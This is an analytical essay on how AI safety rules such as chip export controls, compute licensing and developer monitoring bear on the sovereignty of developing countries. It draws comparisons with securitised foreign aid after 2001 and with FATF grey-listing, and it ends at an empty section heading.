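# How AI safety rules affect sovereignty and outside intervention in developing countries

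## Sovereignty, security and the idea of "securitised" development

AI safety rules are the laws, licences and company policies that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as its use to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A few governments and companies write most of the rules that have real force. The United States decides which foreign buyers can get the most advanced AI chips, and the developers of the leading AI models decide who can use them and for what. A university in Kinshasa that wants a cluster of these chips may have to wait for an American licence. A software firm in Dhaka that has built its product on an American model may lose the product if the developer closes its account.

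Scholars and governments disagree about how to describe AI safety rules that affect developing countries. Some see them as ordinary prudence by the owners of a dangerous technology, and argue that poorer countries gain as much as anyone because they have the least means to cope with its misuse. Others see them as a new form of outside power over states that had no part in making the rules. Much depends on the country. Developing countries, meaning those with low or middle incomes, range from Somalia to Brazil, and a rule that Brazil can bargain over or work around may leave Somalia with no choice. Critics of the rules take most of their concepts from two older bodies of work, on sovereignty and on how foreign aid came to serve the security of donor countries.

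### What sovereignty covers

A state can be sovereign in one sense but not in another. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, an essay on how seldom real states have matched the textbook picture, Krasner (2001) distinguishes four senses. International legal sovereignty means that other states recognise the state as an independent equal that can sign treaties. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, means that no outside power has authority within the state's borders. Domestic sovereignty means that the state has an accepted government that can regulate what happens in the country, and interdependence sovereignty is the ability to regulate what crosses its borders.

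Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and his examples show that a state can have one kind without another. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its own frontiers, yet its Vattelian sovereignty could remain intact so long as no outsider tried to shape its domestic authority. The states of eastern Europe during the Cold War were fully recognised, but the Soviet Union intervened heavily in their governments. The members of the European Union willingly used their legal sovereignty, the right to sign treaties, to give up some of their freedom from outside authority.

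Outside rules are easiest to judge if "sovereignty" means only legal standing and freedom from outside authority, and control is treated separately. No AI rule threatens the legal standing of any developing country. Whether such rules affect its freedom from outside authority is harder to settle. A refusal to sell chips places no foreign authority inside the country, though it may well reduce what the government can do. But if the conditions of a sale require a data centre to admit foreign inspectors, screen its tenants against a foreign list or report on its customers to a foreign ministry, an outsider has gained a say over what happens within the country.

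AI safety rules would not be the first outside limit on countries' autonomy, since loans, treaties and peace settlements have imposed such limits for centuries. Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* (1999) that rulers have usually honoured the principle of legal recognition but have broken the principle of non-intervention much more often. The book's subtitle calls this pattern "organized hypocrisy", meaning that everyone knows the norm and many break it. Non-intervention has been more useful to weak states than to strong ones. Latin American states championed it in the nineteenth century, while the United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s. Showing that an AI rule reduces a country's autonomy therefore proves little. How much autonomy the country loses and whether it agreed to the rule matter more.

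### Degrees of outside intervention

External intervention is any outside action that changes what a state can decide or do at home. The National War College's *Course 1, Syllabus*, a teaching text for American officers, ranks the tools of foreign policy from persuasion, through promises and rewards, to sanctions, covert action and force. Most AI rules belong in the lower half of that range. The mildest set conditions on access, such as letting a country have chips if it guards them in a certain way. Refusing access, or withdrawing access on which people already depend, is more severe. Still more severe, in increasing order, are threatening withdrawal to influence an unrelated policy, imposing general economic sanctions, supporting a government's armed opponents, and invading.

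International law sets a limit somewhere along this scale, but not a precise one. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) recalls states' duty to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" against the political independence of others. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken the customary rule against intervention by training, arming and financing the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court did not treat the American aid cuts and trade embargo as breaches of that rule. A state that simply declines to trade is therefore on fairly safe legal ground, whatever the consequences for the other state.

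Some governments and writers have also argued that a state's protection from intervention depends on its conduct. *Contingent Sovereignty, Territorial Integrity and the Sanctity of Borders* (Elden, 2012) connects this idea, known as "contingent sovereignty", with earlier calls for humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities in another country.

Whether a state consents to an intervention is separate from how severe the intervention is. Krasner sorts breaches of autonomy by whether anyone ends up worse off and whether one side's conduct depends on the other's. Conventions and contracts leave nobody worse off. Under a convention, such as a human rights accord, each government keeps its promise whatever the others do, while each party to a contract performs only if the other does. In coercion, a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off, either by a credible threat or by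 a unilateral move that weakens its bargaining position. In imposition, the weaker state has no choice but to comply, as when the Soviet Union installed communist governments in its satellites.

AI rules are hard to classify as offers or threats because the answer depends on the baseline for judging whether a country is "worse off". Suppose a supplier country offers chips on condition of inspections. Compared with having no chips, the buyer gains by accepting, and the deal is a contract. Compared with the open market of a few years earlier, the buyer has lost something through another state's unilateral act, and the deal looks like coercion. People who disagree about whether export controls are an offer or a threat often agree on all the facts and differ only over this baseline. A country with other suppliers can treat the deal as an offer, but if it has none, its signature is weak evidence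 of consent.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The second body of work starts with scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute in the 1990s, including Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They argued that "security" is more a label than a condition analysts can measure, and that when powerful people attach it to an issue, the effects are large. This process is called securitisation, and Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) is a short guide to the theory's parts.

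Securitisation begins with an ordinary political issue, one that governments spend money on and people argue about under the usual rules. Then someone with standing, called the securitising actor, declares that the issue threatens the survival of something with a claim to survive, called the referent object. The referent object is often the state, but it may be an economy, a religious community or the climate. So far the actor has made only a "securitising move". An article on the website E-International Relations says such moves persuade by stressing urgency, pointing to a moment after which everything else will be irrelevant, and offering a way out. The move succeeds, as Léonard and Kaunert also put it in their summary of the theory, when an audience accepts it. The audience may be the public, a parliament or a small circle of officials. Its acceptance legitimises exceptional measures that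 would have failed under normal procedure.

Critical Legal Thinking illustrates the point by comparing terrorism with road traffic. Traffic kills many more people each year, but governments treat those deaths as a matter for ordinary policy. After September 2001, they used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and several wars.

An issue can be securitised even when the danger is real, as in an epidemic. According to the theory, labelling an issue a security threat narrows debate and deprives the people subject to the measures of the usual means of objecting. The Copenhagen scholars mostly preferred to move issues back into normal politics. Some critics reply that a few problems, including climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment.

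A more technical dispute, over the definition of securitisation, bears directly on AI. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, still requires a political community to share the understanding that the threat is existential. Floyd requires neither an audience's approval nor an existential threat, only that the actor takes action and justifies it by the threat they named. Export controls fit Floyd's version better, because officials can issue them as regulations with little public debate, and the stated danger may be serious without threatening anyone's survival.

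*Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposes a security policy whose referent object, the thing to be protected, is humankind rather than the state, and it treats dangers of human origin as the main threat. Many arguments for AI safety rules have this form. But no parliament represents humankind, so when an American official declares a danger to everyone, an American audience still accepts or rejects the claim. A farmer in Mali is among the people to be protected but has no part in that decision.

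### Duffield's thesis

Mark Duffield, a British scholar who had run Oxfam's programme in Sudan in the late 1980s, linked development and security in *Global Governance and the New Wars* (Duffield, 2009; first published 2001). The book argues that from the 1970s, trade, investment and technology concentrated within and between North America, western Europe and East Asia, while much of the rest of the world lost its place in the formal economy. Duffield uses the phrase "underdevelopment has become dangerous" to describe how the governments of the rich regions changed their view of threats when the Cold War ended. They worried less about armies and more about civil war, crime and terrorism that might spread from poor countries.

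If poverty and bad government cause danger, aid has a larger task than before. It must change the institutions, the balance of power between groups and even the attitudes of whole societies so that they do not produce wars. No single rich government has the means or the legitimacy to do that in another country. Duffield therefore expected and described networks in which donor governments, UN agencies, charities, armed forces and private companies share the work. Policy papers of the time held that development is impossible without security and that security does not last without development.

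Poor states therefore have to qualify for help by meeting standards that others set for their economic policy or the quality of their administration. Duffield describes the result as a graded system that ranges from sanctions against so-called rogue states to conditional partnership with governments that the North can work with. The AI chip rules that the US government wrote in 2025 can be compared to this system because they sorted countries into tiers.

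Duffield's *Development, Security and Unending War* (2007) takes the argument further, describing development as less a way of bettering other people than a way of governing them. Duffield traces it to the colonial idea of trusteeship, in which a guardian rules until the ward has learned to use freedom safely. Duffield quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, who in 2005 called for helping Africa out of self-interest as well as morality, because distant famine and instability lead to conflict, migration and fanaticism. Africa was not then a large source of terrorism, as Duffield points out, but Blair's argument did not depend on its being one.

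The book also differs from the Copenhagen School, whose scholars ask whether an issue ought to count as a security matter at all. Duffield accepts that their concern is important but thinks the link between improving lives and securing order is as old as liberal government, and that the 1990s only revived it. In *Development, Territories, and People*, an article from the same year, Duffield (2007) argues that outsiders still respect the borders of weak states, but that authority over the lives of the people inside has become "internationalized, negotiable, and contingent". In Krasner's terms, these states keep their international legal sovereignty but are losing their Vattelian sovereignty.

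The thesis was influential, though that does not make it correct. The University of Bristol's *Transforming understandings of the merging of development and security*, a submission on the effects of Duffield's research and therefore hardly a neutral source, quotes a 2012 report that credits Duffield with the phrase "the securitization of aid". Duffield's claim concerns the function of aid and does not depend on bad intentions, so it is hard to refute from speeches alone. Blair's appeal is just as consistent with a kinder reading, in which a politician who wanted to help Africa gave sceptical voters a selfish reason to agree. Deciding between the two readings requires evidence on whether the money moved towards the donors' own security and whether its intended recipients lost out as a result.

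### AI safety regimes and their levers

An AI safety regime is a set of rules, with means of enforcement, that its makers justify as a way to prevent serious harm from AI. Most enforcement relies on three mechanisms, or would if governments adopted the schemes now under discussion.

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. An exporter of AI chips compares the chips' performance with a legal threshold, checks the destination and the customer, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. In the US, the Department of Commerce can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. In October 2022 the department restricted high-end chips to slow China's military modernisation. In January 2025 it moved to cover model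 weights too, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Compute licensing would govern the use of compute and not just its sale. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. A company would need permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, or to operate a data centre above a set size. Licensing could also require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to run know-your-customer checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do. Licensing is still mostly a proposal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 came close, but it required companies only to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, not to seek permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

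In developer-led monitoring, the company that developed a model screens its users, checks their usage for signs of misuse, often with the help of other AI models, and removes access where it sees fit. It can do this because the most capable commercial models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, and every request passes through them. The legal basis is the terms of service, a contract that treats a user in Lagos as a customer rather than a citizen. The developer cannot monitor use or remove access in this way when a model is open-weight, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine without the developer's continuing permission.

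All of these depend on a few companies controlling the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits. A government with influence over any one of these companies can affect supply to the whole world. Unlike ideas, chips are also physical objects that officials can count and inspect.

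High costs keep the number of model developers small. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a forecast that the cost of training a leading model will reach a billion dollars by 2027. They report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. They add that rule-making is also concentrated, with a few technology companies setting de facto standards, the United States and the European Union leading in regulation, and most countries outside the West adapting to the outcome. They name China as the notable exception and India as a rising one. African and South-East Asian regional bodies have begun to write their own strategies.

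### Safety, national security and rivalry with China

Governments give at least three reasons for these measures. The first is safety, since a model might help people of any nationality do grave harm, or might itself behave in ways nobody can control. The second, national security, is narrower and concerns harm to one country from its enemies. The third is rivalry, in which a government may want its own industry to lead and China's to lag, even if no particular Chinese system is dangerous.

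One measure can serve all of these purposes at once. The weight given to each is seldom clear from the official text, but the content of the rule offers better clues. A rule meant only for safety would bind domestic companies as tightly as foreign ones and would be relaxed for any country that guarded its chips well. One driven by rivalry would probably favour allies whatever their safeguards, and change when the terms of trade change. The distinction matters to a developing country because it could satisfy a safety rule by improving its safeguards, but it can do very little about the competition between Washington and Beijing.

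### The "LLM Mirage" argument

Recent writers have begun to apply the concept of securitisation explicitly to AI. In *The LLM Mirage*, a paper whose title refers to the large language models behind chatbots, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy rests on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute was used to build it. They suggest that officials came to rely on compute because it is easy to measure and license, unlike intent and actual use.

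Gupta and Reddie support this part of the case with three examples. The Chinese models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 reached a high standard on chips that complied with the export rules. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. Zhousidun, a dataset that originated in China, is used to train an object-detection model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie also trace how the purpose of the rules drifted. The Commerce Department issued its worldwide chip framework in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration let approved Chinese customers buy H200-class chips in return for a share of the revenue,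 which would not reduce any danger the chips posed.

The examples show that compute thresholds miss some weapons. They do not show that large models are harmless, and Gupta and Reddie do not claim this. A compute threshold might be a poor guide to the danger from a drone that recognises a tank, but a fair guide to the danger from a chatbot that helps an amateur with a pathogen.

Their argument about developing countries has much less support and, though it may be right, is still a hypothesis. They write that institutions of the global North lead the securitisation of AI, and that for the global South the resulting safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". They say thresholds keep local innovators out and make them depend on rented Northern services, while the surveillance tools that do threaten people in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America go unregulated. They cite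 other writers for these claims, but give no figures and name no laboratory or country that a threshold held back. They also do not work through the steps of the Copenhagen theory to identify which audience accepted the claim of danger.

As a remedy, they propose replacing compute thresholds with tests of what a system can do. An American standards agency would run the tests on American public computers, with independent researchers and civil society among the overseers. This might well measure danger better, but the US government would still make the decision.

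### Five questions for any outside rule

A measure can therefore be well aimed but unaccountable, or the reverse, so a single verdict of "protection" or "domination" is not enough. Five questions help to assess its aim and its accountability separately.

1. Who named a danger, and what was it? The answer identifies the securitising actor and the referent object, and shows whether the stated harm was to everyone, to one country or to one country's lead.

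2. What power did outsiders gain? A right to refuse a sale is less than a right to inspect, and a right to inspect is less than a right to decide who may use a machine in another country.

3. Did the affected state consent? A signature counts for more where the government took part in drafting the terms, and for less where the alternative was to go without.

4. Whom could its citizens hold to account? Accountability is a duty to give reasons to those affected, who can contest the decision and impose some consequence. An American voter can punish an American president over a chip rule. A Kenyan voter can punish only the Kenyan government, which may have had no part in it.

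5. Could the state refuse or go elsewhere? A rival supplier, an open-weight model or a large home market gives a government room to say no, and these are much more within reach of Brazil or India than of Somalia.

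## Foreign aid after 2001

The best evidence on securitised aid comes from the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Donors then said openly that they gave aid partly to protect themselves, and researchers in Iraq and Afghanistan measured whether it worked.

### Poverty as a threat

The White House wrote in its 2002 National Security Strategy that weak states like Afghanistan could endanger the United States as much as strong ones. It also described disease, war and desperate poverty in Africa as a threat to the American fight against terrorism. Officials began to describe "failed" or "fragile" states as a danger to people far outside their borders. Both are loose terms for countries whose governments cannot keep order or provide basic services.

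Britain is a harder test of the thesis because Tony Blair's government usually spoke of Africa in moral terms. Abrahamsen (2005), in *Blair's Africa*, argues that its dealings with Africa gradually shifted from development and humanitarian duty towards risk, fear and threat. Abrahamsen's companion article, *A breeding ground for terrorists?* (2004), traces the change through ministers' speeches. Blair told the Labour Party in October 2001 that conflicts now rarely stay within national boundaries. In 2002 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, blamed state failure for drugs, violence and crime on British streets. In 2004 a junior minister, Chris Mullin, called terrorism the most immediate practical reason to care about Africa.

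Writing after the attacks, Straw also argued that it was no longer necessary to prove a direct link between a troubled faraway country and order at home, since six months earlier no American could have proved one for Afghanistan. Taken literally, this makes every badly governed country a threat, whatever the evidence about that country. Abrahamsen points out that the cells behind the attacks probably had fewer links to sub-Saharan Africa than to London, Hamburg or Florida. There was a real threat in parts of east Africa, where al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 and killed more than 200 people, most of them Africans. But British ministers treated the threat as if it extended across the whole continent.

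The label affects which ministry takes charge. Abrahamsen expected a development problem to stay with Britain's Department for International Development, and a security problem to move to the Foreign Office and perhaps the Ministry of Defence. There were early signs of this shift. In 2003 Britain launched a counter-terrorism programme for poorer countries, with £20 million for its first three years, and British officials helped rebuild Sierra Leone's intelligence services. Both were small beside British aid to sub-Saharan Africa, which was £528 million in 2001/02. Abrahamsen accepts that most British policy still followed ordinary development thinking, and that reform of the security forces did good in Sierra Leone, where soldiers had long abused civilians.

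The British evidence is therefore much stronger for a change in language than for a change in spending. Abrahamsen considers a more charitable interpretation, that ministers talked about security to win support for aid from voters who cared more about hospital queues, but objects that total aid was still only 0.35 per cent of GDP, half the UN target. However, the government planned to raise aid to sub-Saharan Africa to £1 billion by 2005/06, nearly double the earlier figure, which fits the charitable interpretation better than Abrahamsen allows.

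### Where the money went

More than 40 per cent of the growth in rich countries' aid between 2001 and 2008 went to Afghanistan and Iraq, and about 150 other poor countries shared the rest. These figures come from *Relief agency calls on donors to allocate life-saving aid based on need*, Oxfam's 2011 announcement of its report *Whose Aid is it Anyway?* Oxfam also says that people in the Democratic Republic of Congo received at most $10 per person a year in humanitarian aid, while Iraqis, who were much richer, received over twelve times as much in some years. Oxfam was campaigning against this trend, and its website now marks the full report as withdrawn but gives no reason.

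Even if the figures are right, Afghanistan and Iraq could have received a large share of the increase without aid to other countries falling. Both were also in great need, partly because of wars the donors had fought there. Somalia is better evidence of harm. According to Oxfam, American humanitarian aid to the country fell eight-fold between 2008 and 2010, after the US government listed armed groups in the centre and south as terrorists and stopped funding agencies that could not guarantee that none of the aid would reach these groups. Famine struck southern Somalia in 2011, though drought and the expulsion of aid agencies by the Islamist group al-Shabaab were also causes.

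Pakistan was the third country at the centre of American strategy. In 2009 the US Congress authorised $1.5 billion a year in civilian aid for five years. It also made military aid conditional on, among other things, Pakistan's security forces not subverting the country's political or judicial processes. The Pakistani army protested publicly, and opposition politicians called the terms an insult to national sovereignty. Yet this condition, if strictly enforced, would have protected elected politicians from generals.

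Soldiers also began to run aid projects. Under the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), American officers in Iraq and Afghanistan paid for wells, roads and school repairs in the areas they patrolled. According to a Deutsche Welle interview about Oxfam's findings, American commanders in Afghanistan had over a billion dollars for such projects, more than the Afghan government's health and education budgets combined. Between 2007 and 2009, Australia passed more than half of its aid to Afghanistan through its defence department, which did not have to report on or evaluate the results.

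In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors agreed that recipient governments should lead their own development plans, and that both sides should answer to their citizens for the results. An Oxfam paper on military aid argues that projects meant to win "hearts and minds" are likely to fail to meet these commitments. A village council can complain to a district governor about a badly built school, but it has little influence over a foreign officer who leaves after a year.

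The official definition of aid limited the shift somewhat. The Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts spending as aid only if its main purpose is the recipient's economic development and welfare, and excludes weapons. Recipient countries have no vote on the definition. In February 2016 the committee revised its rules on security spending to accept some training of foreign soldiers, in subjects such as human rights, and some work to prevent violent extremism. CONCORD (2018), a confederation of European development charities, warned that many EU donors meant to bring their aid further into line with foreign and security policy, including by strengthening armies and police forces in partner countries.

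Aid totals leave out much security spending. *Authoritarianism and the securitization of development in Africa* (Fisher and Anderson, 2015) reports that one American fund, Section 1206, spent nearly $2 billion from 2006 on training and equipping foreign forces. Uganda was its third-largest recipient in 2011/12. The paper also notes that the Economic Support Fund, an American account that favours strategically important countries, grew by over 50 per cent after 2000, compared with 14 per cent for the main development account.

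*The securitization of foreign aid* (Brown and Grävingholt, 2016), a book on six of the largest donors, found signs that all six had securitised aid, though to varying degrees, and in some cases found no problem with this. Its closing chapter (Brown, Grävingholt and Raddatz, 2016) adds that the donors' reasons also differed. A comparison with AI therefore needs to name the government and the measure, because "the West securitised aid" is too broad a claim.

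### Whether the aid bought security

Donors defended security-driven aid partly by arguing that it would make everyone safer. The most careful evidence for this comes from Iraq. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) starts from a simple model in which rebels attack, the government fights them and provides services, and residents decide whether to tell the government where the rebels are. Useful services should make residents more willing to share this information, which makes attacks harder to carry out.

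To test the model, Berman and colleagues combined records of about 169,000 attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces with spending on nearly 30,000 small reconstruction projects, almost all of them under CERP. They divided the data into 104 districts and ten half-years, from 2004 to 2008. Commanders spent most where they expected trouble, so the higher number of attacks in districts with more spending did not show that aid caused violence. Berman and colleagues therefore compared changes within each district from one half-year to the next, which removes any fixed differences between districts.

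In this comparison, the projects had no detectable effect before 2007. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents per half-year. Attacks averaged 58.6 per 100,000 over the whole period, and commanders spent about $10.56 per resident in a typical half-year. If the 2007–2008 effect held at that level of spending, it would mean about 17 fewer attacks per 100,000, somewhat under a third of the average. Projects costing up to $50,000 reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. The far bigger reconstruction programmes outside CERP showed no such benefit.

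The result is harder to interpret because in early 2007 the United States sent more troops to Iraq and moved many of them out of large bases into neighbourhoods. Berman and colleagues think this helped officers learn what residents wanted, and they found the same effect after allowing indirectly for troop numbers. But they did not observe residents passing on information, so the mechanism is still an inference. They measured attacks on soldiers and police, and their data undercount violence between Iraqis, so a project could reduce the attacks they measured without making nearby families safer.

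The German development ministry commissioned *Assessing the Impact of Development Cooperation in North East Afghanistan 2005–2009* (Böhnke, Koehler and Zürcher, 2010). Researchers interviewed just over 2,000 heads of household in almost 80 villages in 2007, and a similar number in 2009. All the respondents were men, and the villages lay in only four districts, so the results do not represent Afghan women or the south, where the war was worse.

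More villages reported receiving aid in 2009 than in 2007, but the share of respondents who felt highly threatened rose from under 4 per cent to 46 per cent, and the share who felt threatened by foreign forces rose from 5 to 30 per cent. Böhnke and colleagues found that villagers who had received more aid felt no safer and thought no better of the foreign troops. Aid slightly improved people's opinion of district and provincial government, but the gain soon faded. *Aid, minds and hearts* (2013), a later journal article from the project, also reports that aid brought no gain in perceived security but was associated with greater state legitimacy.

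Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, examined CERP spending in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009 and found no discernible effect on violence. Poulter (2026), in a thesis using surveys from 2008 to 2013, found that people in districts with more aid had worse opinions of national, provincial and local government. That contradicts the German finding on legitimacy, but aid may have gone to districts that were already hostile, as it did in Iraq, where this made the raw figures misleading. Poulter used statistical controls, which reduce this problem but rarely remove it.

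*What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (Zürcher, 2017) reviewed 19 studies, mostly from Afghanistan, Iraq, Colombia, the Philippines and India. On balance, aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and it reduced violence mainly in areas that were already fairly secure. Donors who shifted aid towards war zones to improve safety therefore often made it less valuable to the poor without improving safety.

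### African governments that used the security agenda

Fisher and Anderson argue that donors were not the only actors in four African countries: Chad under Idriss Déby, Ethiopia under the party of Meles Zenawi, Rwanda under Paul Kagame and Uganda under Yoweri Museveni. All four regimes grew out of guerrilla movements and relied on their armies to stay in power. Fisher and Anderson argue that such governments were often "advocates and beneficiaries" of securitisation rather than its victims.

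Ethiopia's invasion of Somalia is their best-documented example. An Islamist movement, the Union of Islamic Courts, took the Somali capital in June 2006. Leaked embassy cables show that American officials advised against an invasion, which they feared would become "Ethiopia's Iraq". Meles compared the Courts to the Taliban, and Ethiopian officials made clear that they were willing to invade anyway. Ethiopia invaded in December, with covert American support. When it then announced that it would leave, Western governments had little choice but to back an African Union force, in which Uganda took the leading role. As a result, the Ethiopian and Ugandan armies both received much more Western training and equipment.

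In 2001 Ugandan officials successfully lobbied the US State Department to put the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, on a list of terrorist organisations. Ten years later President Obama sent 100 military advisers to help hunt the group and said that this served American national security. Fisher and Anderson find that claim unconvincing, since the group was small and had no clear links to global terrorism. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Uganda's government made the securitising move and Washington was the audience that accepted it.

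Uganda and Rwanda opened some areas of policy to donors and closed others. Foreign advisers sat in on some Ugandan cabinet meetings and helped staff the finance ministry. But both governments often refused to show donors their defence accounts, even when donors paid for more than half of all government spending. Donors objected for years before making small aid cuts, which they soon reversed.

Much of this harmed citizens. Fisher and Anderson report that Rwanda's army and security services arrested, intimidated and even assassinated opponents. From 2005 in Ethiopia and from 2010 in Uganda, donors cut or redirected budget support meant to reduce poverty, while military assistance to both countries continued to grow.

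Fisher and Anderson chose countries whose rulers had benefited from the security agenda, so their cases cannot show how common this was. They mention different outcomes in Kenya and Tanzania, where voters' resentment of American interference hurt the governments in office, and in Eritrea, which broke with donors altogether. Interviews and cables also cannot establish how repressive the four regimes would have been without Western help, since former guerrilla commanders might have built large armies anyway. The cases do refute the general claim that poor states had no influence over the security agenda.

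### From state autonomy to citizens' control

An oil pipeline in Chad shows why a state's autonomy is a poor measure of what its people gain or lose. The World Bank helped fund the pipeline on condition that Chad spend 86.5 per cent of the revenue on the priority sectors of health, education and rural development. President Déby's government spent much of the money on arms instead, and argued that security was a priority sector too. The Bank withdrew its support only in 2008, more than five years after evidence of the arms purchases emerged.

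The Bank's condition limited how Chad could spend its own income. By breaking it, the government regained some freedom from outside authority, but Chadians lost money meant for clinics and schools. This was a victory for Chad if judged only by whether outsiders have power over the state, but it looks very different if judged by who had to answer to Chadians. The Bank did not answer to them, and Déby hardly had to either, with French troops helping to put down rebellions in 2006 and 2008.

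Outside support can therefore weaken accountability at home even when the government asks for it. A ruler whose army is partly funded from abroad depends less on taxpayers and voters. Foreign conditions on aid may sometimes strengthen accountability, as the American terms for Pakistan's generals could have done. The people most affected may also live in a third country. Somalis had no say in the dealings between the Ethiopian and American governments that preceded the invasion, though the war was fought in their towns. A government's signature is evidence of its own consent, but how much it reveals about public consent depends on whether the public could have removed that government.

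### What a parallel with AI would need to show

A critic looking for the same pattern in an AI rule would first need to find a claim that developing countries in particular pose a threat. General warnings about dangerous AI are not enough. An official would come closest to Straw's argument by treating weak government anywhere as a danger, without asking for evidence about the country in question. A claim that traders in a named port resell chips to an embargoed buyer is different, because investigators can check it and the country can fix the problem.

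The rule would also have to shift resources or authority, since the British case shows that speeches alone prove little. With aid, what shifted was mostly money, while with AI it would more often be the right to decide who may buy a chip, inspect a data centre or use a model. On this point, critics of AI rules have a stronger case than critics of aid, because a donor that withholds aid keeps its own money, but a government that blocks a chip sale stops another country from buying something with its own money.

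Loss of accountability is the hardest part to establish because it requires a comparison with what came before. Under an open market, a university in Ghana had no right to an explanation from Nvidia, so a licensing system with published criteria and a right of appeal could give it more accountability than it had. A loss would be clear if a decision passed from a national regulator, which local courts and newspapers can question, to a foreign ministry that owes them no reply. It would be equally clear if a president secretly agreed to foreign security terms to get chips, then used the chips to watch the opposition.

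## The international watch list for money laundering

Donors could influence only governments that wanted their aid, but rules against money laundering also affect countries that don't seek aid, because their payments pass through foreign banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, writes these rules. A small group of states sets the standard, and private firms apply most of it. FATF is therefore a precedent for AI safety rules that rely on companies to check their customers, and its effects have been measured better than those of any other precedent.

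FATF's members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The 38 include Russia, which is suspended. Brazil, China, India and Mexico are members, but South Africa is the only African member, and none of the UN's least developed countries belongs. A candidate for membership must be "strategically important", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2017). Most other countries take part through nine regional bodies, which can attend FATF's meetings and join its working groups. Only full members make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so each has a veto in practice. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review from U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, cites critics who say this leaves poorer countries with little influence over the standards, and the reply that giving every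 country an equal vote could weaken the standards.

The standards are 40 recommendations under which states are expected to make money laundering and the financing of terrorism crimes, require banks to identify their customers, and find out who really owns companies. No treaty makes the recommendations binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions belong to FATF's wider network and accept its evaluations.

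### How a country enters and leaves the grey list

FATF and its regional bodies check compliance through mutual evaluations, in which officials from several countries assess another country. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a team of about five experts studies the country's laws and spends around ten working days there. The team and the government then work on the report for at least 27 weeks, and the full meeting of members decides its final wording.

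The report grades the country on each recommendation and on 11 practical outcomes, such as whether it convicts money launderers. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country qualifies for a further review if, for example, it falls well short on 20 or more recommendations or its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes. Members can also nominate a country. They rarely do, but FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 after a request from the United States.

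After a poor evaluation, a country has a year to fix the problems. If FATF thinks it has done too little, the two sides agree on an action plan, the government makes a high-level political commitment to it, and the country goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. A government that refuses can end up on the black list, which in late 2026 contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks all states to apply stricter checks to dealings with countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, to cut banking ties.

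To leave the grey list, a country reports regularly on its reform plan, and inspectors then visit to check that the reforms are working. The process typically takes two to five years. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority explains the steps for a Ugandan audience in *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025).

Every grey-listed government has therefore agreed to its plan, but under threat of being blacklisted. A government can dispute its grades and meet the reviewers before the members decide, but it has no formal way to appeal after that.

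### How banks give the list its force

Grey-listing carries no sanctions. FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a listed country, and it discourages "de-risking", in which banks drop whole classes of customers to avoid risk. Banks often do both anyway because they fear their own regulators. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion, partly over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. A bank that turns away a small customer in Uganda loses only a modest fee, while accepting a bad customer could contribute to such a penalty.

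National rules link the banks' fear to FATF's list. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) notes that the European Union and the United Kingdom use FATF's lists to draw up their own lists of high-risk countries. American law is less direct. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing does not by itself oblige American banks to investigate every customer with a link to a listed country. But when a foreign bank holds an account with an American bank, the American bank must consider how well the foreign bank's home country controls money laundering. A bank in Abidjan needs such an account, called a correspondent account, to make payments in dollars.

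According to Lagarda and Verastegui, many banks build official country ratings into their automatic screening systems and update them only when FATF publishes its decision. A payment that used to go through without review may then have to be checked by an employee, which is slower and costs more.

### What listing costs

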